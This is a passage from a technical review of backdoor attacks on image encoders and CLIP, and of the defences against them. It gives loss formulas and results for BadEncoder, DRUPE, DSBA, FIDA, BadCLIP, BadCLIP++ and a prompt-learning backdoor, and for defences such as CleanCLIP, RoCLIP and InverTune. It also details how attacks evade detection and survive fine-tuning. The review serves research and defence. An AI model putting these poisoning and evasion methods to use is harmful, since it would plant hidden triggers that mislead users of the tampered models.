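$$L_1=-\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2=-\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

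The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default. *L₀* gives every triggered picture an embedding like that of the reference truck. On its own, this term could instead move the truck's embedding towards those of the triggered pictures, leaving them all with an embedding that a classifier would not necessarily label "truck". *L₁* prevents this by keeping the truck's embedding where the clean encoder put it. Carlini and Terzis faced a similar problem with the embeddings of CLIP's captions, and could only make them harder to move by varying the captions.

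An encoder could satisfy both *L₀* and *L₁* by giving every picture the truck's embedding, with or without the trigger, but it would be useless. *L₂* prevents this by requiring clean pictures to keep their original embeddings.

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn. They used a small encoder trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and the victim's task was to classify photographs from STL-10 into ten classes.

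| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1% | 10.4% |
| All three terms | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Without *L₀* | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| Without *L₁* | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| Without *L₂* | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Removing *L₂* also ruined the attack, because the victim's classifier became so inaccurate that it no longer recognised the reference truck.

### Three tasks and three encoders

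The other two tasks were GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of traffic sign, and SVHN, which has digits from photos of house numbers. For each task, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network with two hidden layers on its embeddings. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the picture. It covered about 10% of the picture for the small encoder and 5% for two public encoders, an ImageNet encoder from Google and OpenAI's CLIP. Each attack used a single reference picture.

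| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.1% | 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.8% | 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 58.5% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| Google | STL-10 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 10.2% | 99.99% |
| Google | Traffic signs | 76.5% | 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
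| Google | House numbers | 72.6% | 73.8% | 32.3% | 99.9% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | STL-10 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.4% | 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | House numbers | 70.6% | 70.3% | 20.8% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL-10 | 94.6% | 92.8% | 10.1% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.8% | 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
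| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.7% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 100% |

The attack worked on CLIP in zero-shot classification, even though it left the text encoder unchanged and used a picture as the reference. This is because a clean CLIP already places a photograph of a truck near "A photo of a truck", and *L₁* keeps it there. The last row is weak evidence that the attack worked, because CLIP classified house numbers very poorly and, before the attack, already labelled more than half of the triggered pictures "zero".

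The 11-point gain on house numbers with the CIFAR-10 encoder is also suspicious, because accuracy could not have risen that much if *L₂* had preserved all clean embeddings. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the encoder for these cluttered pictures. *L₂* covers only pictures in the shadow dataset, here CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so the tampered encoder may behave quite differently on other kinds of image. A user who knew the original encoder's score could notice the change.

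The attack can still work when the shadow dataset is quite unlike the original training data. With 10,000 photographs of food as the shadow dataset, the attack success rate was 98.2% on STL-10, 93.3% on traffic signs and 84.8% on house numbers. BadEncoder attacked CLIP without access to its training data, using the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10 instead.

One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues used a white square in one corner, a green one in another and a purple one in the centre, each with its own reference picture. When the triggers targeted airplanes, trucks and horses in STL-10, each worked at least 99.7% of the time. When each targeted a different task, the success rate was 93.4% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two tasks.

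### What the attacker has to guess

The attacker can force a chosen label only if the victim's task includes that class. If the attacker chose trucks and the task has no truck class, the encoder will still produce truck-like features for triggered pictures, and the classifier will presumably assign them whichever of its own labels fits a truck best. The attacker can then cause errors but can't choose which ones. Planting several backdoors improves the odds, but the attacker still has to guess a class for each.

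The attack also depends on the victim's classifier labelling the reference picture correctly. It succeeded 99.7% of the time with one truck photograph, but only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time with two others, used separately, which the classifier did not recognise as trucks. The main results assume a correctly classified reference, which an attacker without the victim's data can't check. Using all three photographs together brought the success rate back to 99.2%, so an attacker can reduce the risk of a bad reference by collecting more pictures.

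These experiments also kept the encoder frozen. Retraining the whole network may weaken the backdoor. In a later attack of the same kind, with the CIFAR-10 encoder applied to STL-10, full retraining cut the success rate from 96.7% to 48.6%. The remaining backdoor is still serious, and retraining a large encoder takes a lot of compute.

### Triggered pictures crowd together

BadEncoder leaves a trace in the embeddings because *L₀* pulls every triggered picture towards the same few references, whatever the picture shows. If two pictures each have a similarity of *c* to one reference, with *c* above 0, their similarity to each other is at least 2*c*² − 1, which is 0.96 for *c* = 0.99. Adding references doesn't necessarily hide this similarity, because pulling the same triggered pictures towards all of them also draws the references together.

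In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of triggered pictures in a BadEncoder model, compared with 0.27 for clean ones. The triggered embeddings also lay well outside the region that clean embeddings occupy. Detectors can look for either sign, so Tao and colleagues designed an attack, DRUPE, that removes both.

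To spread out the triggered pictures, DRUPE makes 50 cropped and recoloured copies of each reference. It keeps these copies close to where the clean encoder puts them, and pushes copies of different references apart. It then moves each triggered picture towards its nearest copy, and adds a term that penalises triggered pictures for being too similar to one another. As a result, the triggered pictures cover more of the target class.

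DRUPE also moves that cloud in among the clean embeddings. It projects both groups onto many random directions, compares their distributions along each, and combines the differences into one number, the sliced Wasserstein distance. If training minimised this distance directly, the encoder could reduce it by squeezing all embeddings together, including the clean ones. DRUPE therefore minimises the distance divided by the spread of the clean embeddings, so that shrinking everything doesn't help.

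The table compares the two attacks, first as an average over nine combinations of training data and task, then on CLIP with zero-shot classification of STL-10. The last row gives the distance divided by the spread.

| Measure | BadEncoder, average | DRUPE, average | BadEncoder, CLIP | DRUPE, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.3% | 80.5% | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| Attack success rate | 99.0% | 97.7% | 99.5% | 91.4% |
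| Similarity of triggered pictures | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Similarity of clean pictures | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Distance, triggered to clean | 12.27 | 0.77 | 12.57 | 1.28 |

Crowding is therefore a by-product of BadEncoder's objective, and an attacker can avoid most of it with only a small drop in success rate. The drop is larger on CLIP, at 8 percentage points. DRUPE also depends on its references, and it succeeded only about 70% of the time when all three were unusual examples of their class.

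However, spreading the embeddings out doesn't make them correct. A triggered picture of a dog still has a truck's embedding, while a second, trusted encoder would still give it a dog's embedding. Chen and colleagues' defence in *The Platonic Defense* relies on this kind of disagreement, and their tests included both BadEncoder and DRUPE.

### A different faint trigger for every picture

A white square is easy to see, but many invisible triggers from attacks on labelled data work poorly on these encoders. According to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025), this is because pictures with such triggers overlap with ordinary augmented pictures, which the encoder has learned to match to the originals.

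Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, avoid this by training the trigger and the encoder together. As in BLTO, a small generator network adds a different faint pattern to each picture. Training alternates between the two networks. The generator learns hard-to-see patterns that bring pictures close to the target class. The encoder learns to respond to those patterns, to preserve clean embeddings as in BadEncoder, and to keep the mean and spread of triggered embeddings similar to those of clean ones.

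DSBA succeeded 93% to 99.7% of the time across nine combinations of training data and task, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. Its altered images had a structural similarity of 0.99 to the originals, compared with 0.82 for BadEncoder's. The attack takes about ten hours on one A100 GPU, twice as long as BadEncoder.

Wang and colleagues present this as a higher success rate than earlier methods, but their main comparison leaves out BadEncoder and DRUPE, which had reported rates of 96% to 99% on much the same tasks. DSBA's real advance is a trigger that people are unlikely to see. The comparison also omits how often the trigger works on a clean encoder, which matters for any optimised trigger because BLTO's fooled clean encoders most of the time.

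### Eyebrows as a trigger

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, applied the provider's attack to face encoders. Their trigger is thicker eyebrows, which a program creates by locating the eyebrows in each photograph and filling them in with dark grey. They first trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with SimCLR on portraits. Acting as the attacker, they then retrained it on 24,939 of these portraits with ten reference pictures.

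FIDA keeps BadEncoder's three terms and adds a fourth. Some filters add noise to each incoming picture and reject it if the output barely changes, because a backdoor tends to hold its target firmly. The new term makes the encoder unstable in exactly this situation:

$$L_3=\mathrm{mean}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(T(x)+\Delta),f'(T(x))\big)$$

Here *T(x)* is the face with altered eyebrows and Δ is random noise. Minimising *L₃* drives the embeddings of the noisy and noise-free versions apart.

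The victim trained classifiers on the frozen encoder to label faces by race, emotion or age. The attack succeeded at least 99.1% of the time on all three, and clean accuracy stayed within about 1 point of the original. When Chen and colleagues left out the fourth term, a noise filter designed for face encoders cut the success rate on the race labels from 99.7% to 1.2%. With the term included, the success rate stayed at 99.8% despite the filter.

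The attack was weaker under other conditions. Success fell to 87.7% for an encoder trained with BYOL and 80.0% for one trained with MoCo v2. Drawn-on glasses worked as a trigger 96.1% of the time, and a beard 81.9%. In a face search on a different dataset, the trigger put someone from the target group among the first five results 93.5% of the time with the tampered encoder and 48.7% with a clean one. In ordinary searches, the tampered encoder ranked the right person first 43.9% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the clean one.

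Strong blur and JPEG compression weakened the attack considerably, which matters because most online photographs are compressed. All the triggers were digital edits, and the researchers have not yet tried real make-up or glasses. They also did not measure how often naturally thick, dark eyebrows would set off the backdoor.

### The provider compared with the data poisoner

Unlike a data poisoner, the provider controls nearly everything up to the download. They can choose the loss, test the trigger on their own stand-in tasks, and start again if it fails. The trigger does not have to work despite augmentations chosen by someone else. When Tao and colleagues compared the two approaches on OpenAI's CLIP, Carlini and Terzis's poisoning attack succeeded 43.7% of the time and BadEncoder succeeded 99.5% of the time.

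The high success rates of provider attacks show what a tampered encoder can do once a victim has chosen it. They are little evidence of how easily an outsider could corrupt someone else's encoder. Jia and colleagues state that their attack only works on people who use an encoder from an untrusted source. Someone who poisons training data doesn't need the victim's trust, because a reputable company may train on the poisoned images and publish the backdoored encoder under its own name.

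Comparing a download's checksum with the official file's exposes a copy altered by a third party, but not a backdoor that the original company planted or unknowingly trained into the encoder, because the official file already contains it.

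## Removing a CLIP backdoor by fine-tuning

A user who suspects that a downloaded CLIP model has a backdoor can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on trusted image-caption pairs, without knowing the trigger or the target. Fine-tuning continues to train the suspect model, whereas the distillation that Saha and colleagues tested trains a new encoder to imitate it. Since 2023, researchers have published several fine-tuning defences for CLIP and several attacks designed to survive them.

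### CleanCLIP

In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. They used Carlini and Terzis's method to give 1,500 of the pictures a trigger and a false caption about bananas. When the trigger was a patch, the model labelled 99.9% of triggered ImageNet pictures "banana".

In the poisoned CLIP model, the trigger overrode nearly everything else in a picture. The average cosine similarity between a picture's embeddings with and without a faint blended trigger was 0.19, compared with 0.80 in a clean model.

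To repair the model, they fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs from the same dataset, with the loss

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{pair}}+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\big(L_{\mathrm{image}}+L_{\mathrm{text}}\big)$$

*L*<sub>pair</sub> is CLIP's ordinary loss, which matches images with captions. *L*<sub>image</sub> matches each image with an augmented copy of itself, as SimCLR does, and *L*<sub>text</sub> matches each caption with a copy with some words changed. Both weights are 1 by default. The table shows the attack success rate for four triggers and the clean accuracy of the patch model.

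| Fine-tuning loss | Clean accuracy | Patch | Blended pattern | Slight warp | Patch, captions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary loss only | 18.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% |
| Added losses only | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| CleanCLIP (both) | 18.1% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss had almost no effect on the backdoor. The clean pairs contain no triggers, and the model already matches them about as well as it can, so training does little to change how the encoder responds to the patch.

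The added losses don't expose the encoder to the trigger either. Bansal and colleagues argue that these losses work by training each encoder independently of the other, which weakens the link between the trigger and the word "banana". But used alone, they also reduce the model's accuracy by almost a third, so they evidently weaken true links between images and words too. The ordinary loss can restore the true links because the clean pairs contain examples of them and none of the false one. After CleanCLIP, the similarity between a picture and its triggered version was back up to 0.72.

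This also fits the result of training with both losses from the start on the poisoned data, where the attack success rate was still between 88% and 99% for three of the four triggers. The added losses can't remove a false match that training on the poisoned pairs reinforces in every epoch.

If the user has labelled pictures for a particular task, supervised training works even better. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 0.2%. But it adapts the encoder to one set of labels, whereas CleanCLIP keeps the model usable for zero-shot classification.

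### When the backdoor is harder to remove

CleanCLIP needs a fair amount of clean data. With 50,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 50% of the time, although the blended and warped triggers almost never worked. The source of the data also matters. With 100,000 pairs from COCO, another captioned dataset, the patch worked 29% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 15%.

How the model acquired the backdoor also affects how well CleanCLIP removes it. With λ₂ raised to 8, CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 7.7% when the 1,500 poisoned pairs were among 3 million, and about 14% when they were among 500,000. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP, using 250,000 clean pairs, then cut the success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

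Some variants of CLIP, such as SLIP, already include an image-to-image loss in pretraining. Fine-tuning with a similar loss may do less to remove a backdoor from these models, because the backdoor formed despite that loss. Bansal and colleagues had such models from testing both losses on poisoned data, but did not report trying to clean them.

CleanCLIP did less well in later tests. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), which introduced a competing fine-tuning defence called PAR, tested CleanCLIP on eight triggers. CleanCLIP removed one completely, but another still worked 62% of the time.

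### Defending during pretraining

A developer who trains CLIP from scratch can try to stop the false link from forming, which requires control of the training run but no clean data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which relies on the model learning clean pairs faster than poisoned ones. Clean pairs about the same subject reinforce one another, while poisoned pairs get less help from the rest of the data, so the image and caption in a poisoned pair become similar more slowly.

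In every third epoch, RoCLIP therefore ignores the original captions and matches each image with the most similar caption in a pool of recent ones, which is about 2% as large as the dataset. A photograph of a deer will probably get a caption about deer even if its original caption was falsely about trucks, which weakens the image's link to trucks. RoCLIP also augments the images and captions in every epoch.

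Yang and colleagues trained CLIP on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, including 150 whose images contained a trigger patch. The RoCLIP defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. Targeted poisoning worked on 15 of 16 images without RoCLIP and on two with it.

The paper describes zero-shot performance as similar to an undefended CLIP's, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of nearly a third. Linear probes became more accurate on nine of ten datasets, mostly because of the augmentation. Augmentation may also account for most of the protection against the patch. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, augmentation without the caption pool cut the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.3%. The pool mattered more for targeted poisoning, where it cut the success rate from 12.5% to 0%.

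SafeCLIP, a later method from the same group, trains in stages and filters out pairs that look poisoned. In tests reported in *BadCLIP++*, it cut the success rate of all 13 attacks to below 0.4%, whereas RoCLIP left the ordinary patch attack at 91%. But SafeCLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 20.9% when the data contained no poison, compared with 59.7% for the original model. Both defences are meant for pretraining, but these tests started from OpenAI's finished CLIP, so the results are a poor guide to how either would perform when training from scratch. When Huang and colleagues trained from scratch, neither defence stopped targeted poisoning.

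### BadCLIP: a trigger that already resembles the target

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to survive CleanCLIP. (Bai and colleagues gave the same name to a different attack that year, on prompt learning.) An arbitrary patch has nothing to do with bananas, so the attacker has to change the encoder considerably to link the two, and fine-tuning can undo the change. Liang and colleagues instead look for a patch that the clean encoder already places near bananas in the embedding space, so planting the backdoor takes only a small change to the weights. Clean fine-tuning also corrects little, because the clean data include real bananas and reinforce the link between that region and the word "banana".

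They keep OpenAI's CLIP fixed and optimise only the patch *b*, minimising

$$L=L_{\mathrm{text}}+\lambda_1\max\big(0,\;d(x\oplus b,r)-\lambda_2\,d(x\oplus b,x)+\eta\big)$$

*L*<sub>text</sub> is the contrastive loss between the triggered picture and real captions about bananas. In the second term, *d* is the distance between two image embeddings, *x* is the original picture and *r* is a photograph of a real banana. The experiments set λ₂ and η to 1, so this term is zero when the triggered picture's embedding is closer to the banana's than to the original's by at least 1.

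The attacker then pastes the finished patch on 1,500 pictures, gives them real captions about bananas, and fine-tunes CLIP on these and about 498,500 clean pairs. A third of the pictures are ones CLIP nearly classifies as bananas, a third look nothing like bananas, and the rest are chosen at random. The patch is the same size as the one Carlini and Terzis used.

The next table gives the attack success rate for zero-shot classification on ImageNet, before and after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs from Conceptual Captions. TrojVQA was first developed to attack models that answer questions about pictures.

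| Attack | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 96.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% |
| Blended pattern | 97.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| TrojVQA | 98.2% | 84.5% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |

After CleanCLIP, BadCLIP succeeded 45.3 percentage points more often than TrojVQA, which is the paper's headline margin. Without a defence, the gap was less than one point. These results are for one target class and a ResNet-50. When the clean pairs came from a different dataset, SBU Captions, BadCLIP still succeeded 87.2% of the time and TrojVQA 49.0%.

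Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the plain-patch backdoor here, although it had almost no effect on the models that Bansal and colleagues poisoned from scratch. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues added the backdoor to a finished model in ten epochs at a low learning rate, which may make it easier to remove than one learned throughout pretraining. Most later studies also add their backdoors by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, so their defences may look stronger than they would against a model poisoned from the start.

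Both halves of the objective contribute. After CleanCLIP, a patch optimised only against captions worked 74.5% of the time, one optimised only against images 65.2%, and one optimised against both 87.6%. The choice of pictures added another two points. However, *InverTune* found that BadCLIP's triggered images form their own cluster, so their similarity to real banana pictures shouldn't be overstated.

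An optimised patch might also fool a clean model, as BLTO's trigger often did, and then cleaning the model wouldn't help. The main results for BadCLIP don't include how often its patch fools a clean model. But *InverTune* found that a clean CLIP's embeddings of pictures with and without the patch overlapped completely, which suggests that poisoned training creates most of the effect.

### BadCLIP++

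*BadCLIP++*, a February 2026 successor by some of the same researchers, makes the poisoned pairs less conspicuous. The trigger looks like a small QR code and can appear anywhere in the picture. The false caption keeps the original text and inserts a phrase about the target. The attacker also optimises the trigger and chooses which pictures to poison so that triggered images cluster tightly near the target.

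An attacker who controls the training can add two more terms to the loss. One penalises changes to weights that matter for the model's normal behaviour. The other keeps images and target captions aligned, and leads training to weights where small changes barely affect the loss.

The paper offers a mathematical argument that a backdoor of this kind resists clean fine-tuning. Let *g*<sub>clean</sub> and *g*<sub>bd</sub> be the gradients of the ordinary CLIP loss on clean and on triggered pairs. A fine-tuning step of size *s* then changes the loss on triggered pairs by

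$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{bd}}\leq-s\,g_{\mathrm{bd}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{clean}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2\|g_{\mathrm{clean}}\|^2$$

where κ measures the curvature of the loss. To remove the backdoor, fine-tuning has to raise this loss. The theorem says that the two gradients don't oppose each other if the triggered images lie close enough to the target class and the target class lies far enough from the others. When the gradients point partly the same way and the step is small, a clean step then lowers the backdoor's loss or leaves it unchanged. With low curvature, this holds for larger steps too. The argument covers small steps with the ordinary loss. It doesn't cover CleanCLIP's added losses, or a defence that trains on a reconstructed trigger.

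The experiments used the same ResNet-50 and poisoning rate as the 2024 attack. CleanerCLIP is a later version of CleanCLIP with more elaborate changes to the captions.

| Defence | Accuracy of an unpoisoned model | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| CleanCLIP | 55.4% | 17.1% | 89.6% | 99.98% |
| CleanerCLIP | 56.0% | 38.8% | 1.6% | 96.3% |
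| RoCLIP | 58.3% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| SafeCLIP | 20.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The BadCLIP++ abstract gives a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but these results contradict that figure for CleanerCLIP, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. BadCLIP++ did better than its predecessor against the defences that left the model usable. It also worked 65% of the time in a physical test with real scenes, where the 2024 trigger never worked.

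This attack resists CleanCLIP in large part because the attacker controls training. With only the new captions, trigger and choice of pictures, its success rate after CleanCLIP was 81.1%, compared with 89.6% for the 2024 attack. Adding the alignment term, which requires control of training, raised the rate to 99.98%. An attacker who can only contribute data would still get the less conspicuous poison, but not that success rate.

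### InverTune: reconstructing the trigger first

CleanCLIP trains the whole model without any idea of what the backdoor is. *InverTune*, presented at the NDSS security conference in the same month as BadCLIP++ appeared, first tries to reconstruct the backdoor and then changes only the parts of the network that respond to it. It has three steps:

1. It finds a single disturbance that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible, without choosing a target. In a backdoored model, the easiest mistake tends to be the attacker's target. The defender compares predictions on disturbed and clean pictures and picks the class whose share rises most.
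2. It searches for a small patch or pattern that sends pictures to that class. The search also rewards patterns that leave the picture and its embedding as close as possible to the original.
3. It finds the layers and neurons that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. It retrains only those, so that they respond alike to pictures with and without it, while a second loss preserves the model's existing matches between clean images and text.

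When BadCLIP targeted "mushroom", the first step increased mushroom predictions from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The runner-up, "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained about 1,000. The reconstructed trigger worked 89.7% of the time, nearly as well as the original.

The whole procedure takes about two hours on one RTX 4090 GPU. It uses 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures, and the last step needs only 64. The other defences in the comparison each had 500,000 clean image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions.

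| Defence | Patch: clean accuracy | Patch: success | BadCLIP: clean accuracy | BadCLIP: success | BadCLIP: success, vision transformer (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 87.7% | 58.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 33.7% | 54.2% | 86.0% | 91.6% |
| CleanCLIP | 51.9% | 4.6% | 54.2% | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| CleanerCLIP | 51.9% | 3.9% | 51.7% | 21.2% | 64.6% |
| PAR | 53.6% | 6.0% | 51.0% | 17.8% | 76.4% |
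| InverTune | 56.1% | 0.02% | 55.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Across all six attacks, the average success rate on ImageNet fell from 90.2% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The abstract gives average drops of 97.87% in attack success and 3.07% in clean accuracy, but those figures match the percentage-point drops for BadCLIP alone.

The effectiveness of the older defences depends heavily on the architecture. After PAR, BadCLIP's success rate was 1.2% on a larger ResNet but 76.4% on the vision transformer. Results also vary between laboratories. After CleanerCLIP, BadCLIP's success rate was 1.6% in the *BadCLIP++* tests and about 20% here, even though both used "banana" as the target.

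InverTune depends on its first step, identifying the backdoor's target class. When the researchers supplied the wrong class, "agaric" worked almost as well as the true target, "mushroom", but with "bee" the attack still succeeded 78.9% of the time. The defender also has to choose from a fixed list, here ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while a CLIP backdoor can target any phrase. The researchers expect that a related class on the list would usually be close enough, but "agaric" is their only example, and in that test the true target was on the list.

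The InverTune paper tested two attacks by someone who knows the defence in full. The first added a term to BadCLIP's objective that makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. The second optimised the trigger only to be hard to reconstruct, and relied on the poisoned fine-tuning to make it effective. This second attack partly succeeded, since the reconstructed trigger worked only 63.5% of the time. The reconstruction was still good enough for the defence's last step, and InverTune reduced the success rate of both attacks to about 0.1% or less.

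This is better evidence than there is for most defences in this exchange, but both attacks tried to disrupt the second step, and InverTune identified the target correctly each time. An attacker who knows the method would have more reason to interfere with the first step, where a mistake does the most damage, perhaps by planting extra backdoors as decoys. When one model contained four backdoors, a single round of InverTune left three of them working 21% to 23% of the time, and a second round reduced all four to below 2.5%. However, those four were independent attacks, none designed to hide another.

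Neither *InverTune* nor *BadCLIP++* tests the InverTune defence against the BadCLIP++ attack, although *BadCLIP++* covers nineteen other defences. The outcome is hard to predict because BadCLIP++ protects its backdoor against small changes to the weights made with clean data, while InverTune trains directly against a reconstructed trigger. BadCLIP++ also pulls triggered images tightly towards one target, which may even make that target easier to identify. Both papers use older models, mainly OpenAI's CLIP from 2021, and neither tests SigLIP 2.

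## A backdoor in a learned prompt for CLIP

CleanCLIP, InverTune and the other defences in the last section repair CLIP's encoders. They have nothing to repair when the backdoor is in a learned prompt, a small extra file that leaves both encoders unchanged.

### How prompt learning works

CLIP's text encoder first converts the words of a class description into vectors, so the description, or prompt, doesn't have to consist of real words. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp, which learns some of these vectors from labelled pictures:

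1. CoOp puts a few context vectors, for instance four, before the class name, where "a photo of a" would stand. Every class gets the same ones.
2. The frozen text encoder turns each sequence into a text embedding, and CLIP scores the training pictures against these as in zero-shot classification.
3. Training adjusts the context vectors to raise the probability of the correct label. Neither encoder changes.
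4. The user saves the vectors. Four vectors of 512 numbers each take up about 8 kilobytes.

CoOp tends to overfit the classes it trains on. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) addressed this with CoCoOp, which adds a small network that adjusts the prompt for each picture. The file is still small, but the text embeddings now depend on the picture, so someone who can alter the picture can change the text embeddings as well as the image embedding.

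### A trigger that changes the prompt

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, built a backdoor on this design. (This is not the BadCLIP of Liang and colleagues.) The attacker provides prompt learning as a service, knows CLIP's weights, and has 16 labelled pictures per class. A two-layer network *h*, the context generator, takes the picture's embedding and produces four context vectors. With *c_i* for the name of class *i*, the classifier compares the similarities

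$$s_i(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f_V(x),\,f_T(h(x),c_i)\big)$$

The trigger δ is a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, which changes no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 255. The attacker trains the generator and the trigger together to minimise

$$L=-\mathrm{mean}\,\log p(t\mid x+\delta)-\mathrm{mean}\,\log p(y\mid x)$$

where *t* is the target class and *y* the correct label. The first term sends triggered pictures to the target, and the second keeps the classifier accurate on clean ones. For the first three epochs only the trigger changes, then both train for ten more. Without this warm-up the attack succeeded just as often, but clean accuracy was about 2 points lower.

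### Why it helps to move both embeddings

With a hand-written prompt, the text embeddings are fixed, so the trigger has to move the image embedding all the way to the target. Here the trigger enters the formula through both *f_V* and *h*, so the text embedding can also move towards the image embedding. If an attack has to close an angle of 20 degrees, the image embedding might move by 5 degrees and the text embedding by the other 15. A faint trigger can be enough because the generator can learn to react strongly to a small change in the image embedding.

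Measurements fit this account. Bai and colleagues found that triggered images still clustered by their true content, whereas most backdoors in image classifiers gather them in one cluster. The triggered images were most similar to the target when both encoders received triggered input. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that the image embeddings of clean and triggered images largely overlapped, while the generator's outputs for triggered images formed a tight cluster.

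The attack needs little data because it trains a small network and a noise pattern, not an encoder. On STL-10, it succeeded 98.6% of the time with 160 labelled pictures in total. BadEncoder, which retrains the image encoder, reached 99.96% with 50,000 additional pictures, 92.5% with 5,000 and 17.4% with 1,000. The comparison also favours Bai's attack because it optimises its trigger, while BadEncoder uses a plain white square.

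In an ablation, Bai and colleagues repeated the attack with context vectors that were the same for every picture, so the trigger could change only the image embedding. With the same 16 pictures per class and the same limit on the trigger, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time on classes from the training data. On new classes its success rate fell to 2.2%, compared with 99.0% for the full attack. A faint trigger and a small dataset are therefore nearly enough without changing the text embeddings, as long as the classes stay the same. A trigger trained against fixed text embeddings probably works only against the class names it was trained with, while a generator that responds to the trigger also changes the embeddings of new names.

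### Results on 11 datasets

The 11 datasets include ImageNet and datasets of pets, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and human actions. Bai and colleagues trained on half of each dataset's classes and tested on both halves. The table gives averages over all 11.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy, trained classes | Clean accuracy, new classes | Success, trained classes | Success, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
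| Hand-written | 69.3% | 74.2% | – | – |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | – | – |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% | – | – |
| Backdoored | 79.6% | 69.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The attack success rate was at least 96.9% on every dataset, for both trained and new classes. Clean accuracy fell only slightly on average, but on new breeds in the pets dataset it was 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for CoCoOp and 97.3% for hand-written prompts. A customer who tested those breeds might notice the drop.

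In the longer version of the paper by Bai and colleagues, the attack succeeded 88% to 98% of the time on three datasets with only one labelled picture per class, and more than 98% of the time with four. Lowering the limit on the trigger from 4 to 1, which makes it fainter, made almost no difference.

A generator and trigger trained on ImageNet also worked on ten other datasets, with a success rate of 100% on nine and 99.8% on the tenth. Average clean accuracy on these ten was 65.3%, close to CoCoOp's 65.7%. However, the target was still ImageNet's first class, a fish called the tench, which was apparently added to each dataset's list of classes for the test. A real food classifier would have no tench class, so the attacker would still have to guess a class that it does have, as with BadEncoder.

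Jindal and colleagues repeated the attack on ten of the datasets and got similar results, with success rates of 99.0% on trained classes and 96.7% on new ones. In the audit by Xiang and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell to chance when they removed either the prompt or the noise trigger, so the trigger alone does not fool a clean CLIP.

### Visual prompts, adapters and low-rank updates

Learned prompts are one of several ways to adapt CLIP with little compute. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) lists them alongside adapters and low-rank updates, and any of the three could contain a backdoor.

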